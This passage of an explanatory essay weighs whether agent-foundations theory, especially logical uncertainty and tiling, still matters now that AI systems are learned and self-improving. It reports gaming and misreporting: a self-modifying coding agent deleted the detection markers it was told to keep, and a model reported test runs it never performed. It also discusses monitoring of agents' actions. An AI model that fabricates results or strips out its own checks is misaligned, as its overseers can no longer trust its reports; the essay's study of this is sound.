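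MIRI's priorities also depended on whether theory could influence what people built. If it could not, MIRI might produce an excellent account of a kind of AI that nobody made, however hard alignment turned out to be. Soares cited as a precedent the work of Judea Pearl and others on probabilistic graphical models, diagrams that show how uncertain quantities depend on one another. In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems from large collections of hand-written rules, and they could have concluded that nothing more principled was possible. Soares said that graphical models then replaced a class of these improvised methods. The commenter who had proposed testing childlike AIs replied that this had happened in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others hand-written rules had lasted for decades until neural networks replaced them. If the commenter was right, the largest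 change in how people build AI came from neural networks, whose results their users often could not explain.

Soares predicted in a 2015 essay that work on these gaps would be useful regardless of what form advanced AI took or when it arrived. But Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

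## Have learned AI systems made the gaps less important?

In November 2025 Cole Wyeth, one of the researchers who settled the grain of truth problem for purely Bayesian players, questioned whether AI safety still needs a theory of unfinished computations. *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety*, which Wyeth wrote during a University of Sydney program on the mathematics of AI safety, argues that the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty (the essay's "computational uncertainty") matters less than it did when MIRI chose its problems. Wyeth did not intend the essay as an attack on basic theory, and believes that building superintelligence safely will require much deeper concepts than engineering has supplied so far.

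Wyeth traces those problems to an older plan for building AI. People would write a "seed" program in code they understood, and it would grow more capable by rewriting that code. The Löbian obstacle arises because the seed would need grounds for trusting a successor whose computations it could write down but not predict. In deep learning, developers instead adjust the numbers in a neural network until it does well on vast amounts of data, and nobody writes the reasoning that results.

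### Ordinary uncertainty about a network

Wyeth compares the study of neural networks to neuroscience. Suppose a neuroscientist watches a live recording of someone's neurons and tries to predict what the person will say next. The recording is so detailed that her best model can't process it in time, so she feeds a few summary statistics into a simpler model. Wyeth argues that she is in much the same position as a colleague whose sensors recorded only those statistics. She has all the data, so strictly speaking she is uncertain about a computation, but for practical purposes she is just missing some information.

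The same goes for people who study networks. They can run a network on any particular input, but they don't know which inputs it will be given. They can test it, form theories about it and check those theories, as scientists do with anything else.

This is a fair description of most research on neural networks but is less convincing for failures so rare that practical testing would probably never reveal them. Such failures can still add up over a billion uses. Wu and colleagues' estimates of rare events show that a network's weights can contain information about its behavior that such testing would miss, although nobody yet knows how to extract it from a large language model.

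The comparison with the neuroscientist also concerns only what people know about a network. A network that writes software or plans an experiment has to estimate the results of computations it hasn't finished, and the comparison has no bearing on how well it does that.

### Theorems without a theory

Recent mathematics is the best evidence that learned systems can form such opinions well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

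Long before they could prove anything, Alpöge and Claude had to judge which intermediate claims were probably true and which approaches deserved more work, because nobody finds a proof like that by trying every possible sequence of steps. Claude's developers had no agreed theory of logical uncertainty to give it, so an AI can reason well about mathematics without one.

Soares instead feared that people could build a highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning and would then struggle to align it. The first part of that fear has largely come true. The proof is weaker evidence about the second part, because mathematicians could rely on Lean to check it and didn't have to trust Claude's judgment. This resembles the design in which an untrusted suggester proposes actions and a simple verifier checks the proofs. Nobody has a comparable tool for checking whether an AI's plan is good for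 people.

Wyeth also worries that the general problem of computational uncertainty is intractable, roughly as hard as the main open problems of complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task requires. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been an open problem in the field since the late 1970s. P versus NP was still open in early December.

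The difficulty of the problem depends on what a solution must do. A fast method that was always nearly certain of the right answer to questions such as "does this puzzle have a solution?" would prove that P equals NP, which most experts think is false. Logical induction has a much weaker goal, and Garrabrant and colleagues achieved it without resolving any question like whether P equals NP, but their method doesn't guarantee when its estimates will become accurate. Wyeth's advice to work out which parts of the problem must be solved for safety, and to study those, is sound either way.

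### Self-modification by trial and error

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's self-rewriting but replaced its proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Each round then goes roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
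2. A language model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement to the agent.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps any agent that can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

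Some of the useful changes were mundane. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and a descendant added a tool for replacing a single passage. Others were less predictable. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that line before it reached the best agent.

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up over many rewrites. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, found in the public logs that only 49% of the attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, so the risks here were not small. The system survived because a broken copy does not replace its parent. This answers Yudkowsky's concern well as long as the tests detect the damage and the copy can do no harm while they run.

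An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how the first condition can fail. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes reported results of software tests it had never run. The researchers gave the system the task of reducing this behavior, scored from 0 to 2. To detect invented results, they had the agent's program insert special markers whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had invented a result.

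One agent scored 1.67 with a partial but honest solution that included deleting made-up results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find, so the model could go on inventing results. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

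A search guided by that score alone would rank the second agent higher. People saw the problem because they could read a short change to a Python program. The same problem would be much harder to see in altered neural network weights.

The Darwin Gödel Machine never alters such weights, and it can't change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. A procedure developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped with grading mathematics. The tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. The researchers do not consider self-accelerating improvement established yet.

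### What the agents know about their own edits

A high score for the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't show that its agents reason well about their own code, since keeping the best of many random changes could also raise the score.

Rong He found a way to separate the two. For most edits, the system had chosen at random which of the parent's failures to show. If seeing a failure helps guide the edit, the new agent should fix that failure more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of failure had made no difference. The test had about an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points.

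A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. In a simulation of the run where edits had no effect on average, selection alone brought the median best score to 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Other explanations are possible, since the edits were meant to be general improvements, and one that removed a cause shared by every failure would help all the failed tasks equally. But these gains don't prove that learned agents understand their own code well enough to improve it deliberately.

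A second experiment in the same study had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revise its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong. This time the feedback clearly helped with that question, which the revised version answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had got wrong. Yet the overall score fell by an average of 19 points, and only 4 of 27 revisions raised it. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because of their form, for example by running out of space before reaching an answer. In a follow-up where the model could not change the instruction about length and format, revisions of the same kind lowered the score by at most about one point on average.

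The experiment also tested whether the model could explain its own mistakes. The researcher planted a bad rule in the instructions, telling the model to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the marking scheme required "5". In 12 cases, the model saw one of these failures and had to diagnose it. It mentioned the rule in seven cases, but in six of those it attributed the error to breaking the rule rather than following it. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem. The model did better with a rule about rounding, correctly identifying overuse of the rule as the cause in five of six cases.

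These few cases come from a small model, so they are poor evidence about the best current systems. But they show that a model whose behavior depends on a text it can read may still give a false account of what the text makes it do. The introspection theorem for logical inductors implies that an inductor can't keep making similar errors about its own prices forever, but no comparable guarantee covers a trained network's account of itself.

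Predicting whether an edit will help before running it is a problem of logical uncertainty in miniature. The new code is fully known and only its results are missing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the Gödel machine ideal, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. If an agent and its descendants have s successes and f failures on the test tasks, the average rating is

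(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

With 30 successes and 18 failures, this estimate is 31/50, or 62%. For a version with no results yet, it is 1/2, regardless of what its code contains.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to improve prediction by looking at the edit itself. Each run tested 96 edits and fitted a simple formula that predicts success from the parent's score and eight numbers summarizing the changed text. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success was only 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no better than chance. The formula still helped. With GPT-4o on one set of coding problems, a search guided by it ended with an agent that solved 87.0%, against 84.2% when the formula used only the parent's score.

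The predictor was a formula fitted from outside, so the result doesn't measure how well an agent can foresee the effects of its own edits. The result does suggest that a rough method trained on past results can be useful without a general theory. It also suggests how much a better method could improve on predictors this simple.

### Training a successor

Wyeth's main argument is that an AI building its successor would probably train a new network, as human engineers do, rather than study its own code and prove things about a rewrite. This is because a modern system consists of trillions of numbers that nobody can read, including the system itself. The AI would then face the same alignment problem as human engineers. Wyeth argues that if people can align the first AI that is a more capable engineer than they are, it should be able to align its successor by similar means.

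Anthropic's figures support the first part of this. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) covers a report the company published in September. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and collaborated with people on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

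In October, Anthropic filed for a stock market listing. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing said that Claude made over 90% of September's code contributions and that the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The filing did not define a "contribution" or say how much of the code went into use without human changes. More code also doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress.

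This work proceeds without a proof that the next model will be trustworthy. Anthropic relies on checks instead. It screens every action its agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000. That count excludes any actions the screening should have blocked but missed. The company also plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

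So the figures support Wyeth's picture of how AI gets built, but they can't show whether one aligned system will reliably produce another, which the argument needs. Anthropic has called alignment under full self-improvement one of the things it is least certain about. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) quotes the company's concern that rare cases of misalignment could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood". Wyeth does not claim otherwise, and states explicitly that the chain needs a first aligned system and that handing the whole problem to AI won't supply one.

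Demski had already given a reason to reject the distinction between the two problems. He treats alignment as the study of how to build trustworthy systems, and tiling as the study of when one mind can trust another. It makes no difference whether the successor is a rewritten program or a newly trained network. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI is in the same position as an AI deciding whether to rely on its successor, because each has to judge something more capable whose particular actions it can't predict. If Wyeth is right that the AI engineer would face our alignment problem, that is a reason to study trust in general, and the theory would then apply to every step in the chain, including people's decision whether to trust the first AI.

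The weak point in this reply is that tiling results, as Demski acknowledges, are very theoretical and have a long way to go before engineers can learn anything non-obvious from them. MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists two lines of work in its profile *Abram Demski*. One is to develop the theory until it yields advice for building language models. The other is to guess what that advice would be and start testing it now. Until one of them produces something engineers can use, Demski's argument is a reason to want a theory of trust but little evidence that researchers will have one in time.

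### Can AI judge the research?

AI might produce the theory if people can't do so in time. Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably prove theorems about logical inductors. But the hard part in this field has often been finding the right definition, as when Garrabrant thought of treating probabilities as prices. Finding one takes judgment about which ideas are promising, and a proof checker like Lean can't check whether a definition captures what people care about.

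Baig, Joren and Benton tested such judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model's choices matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

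With 92 independent pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is therefore only weak evidence of skill, and small differences between older and newer models may be luck. The gap between the models and the human score is harder to attribute to luck. Models that improved greatly at mathematics over the same months showed no clear improvement on this task.

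A different experiment suggests the opposite. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Choosing the next step in a project already under way may be easier than judging whether the project is worth starting. It is also easier to check, since the researchers can see how the step turned out.

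These results count against leaving alignment research to AI systems and simply accepting their conclusions. They are a much weaker argument for a formal theory of reasoning, because the experts who set the standard on TASTE don't have such a theory either.

### What would we want if we thought for longer?

Wyeth concedes that a theory has one use that better training would not replace. People often want an assistant to do what they would choose if they had more time to think. Suppose someone asks an AI to manage their savings as they would after a year of study. They will never do that study, so the instruction refers to the result of a computation that nobody will finish. The AI has to estimate that result to follow the instruction. To judge how well it did this, people need an account of what makes one estimate better than another, and of what it means for a limited mind to have thought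 for longer.

Wyeth is also sympathetic to the related idea that researchers might learn which kinds of AI are safe to build by asking which computations people know how to delegate. People seem to know how to delegate theorem proving, because a simple program can check the proofs, but they don't yet seem to know how to delegate judging safety proposals.

Wyeth still doubts that these questions are what holds safety back. On this view, the main problem is getting an AI to pursue any particular goal, and working out exactly what the goal should be comes second. The agent that deleted the markers fits that view. Its designers knew they wanted the model to stop inventing results, but they failed because their score measured something slightly different.

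The two researchers are closer than this disagreement suggests. Wyeth finds Demski's general line of argument plausible but sees a stronger connection between trust and theories of how minds form concepts, including Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation. In the *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski calls condensation the main source of hope for the year's research. It might let researchers define alignment in a way that still makes sense when an AI comes to describe the world in different terms from ours.
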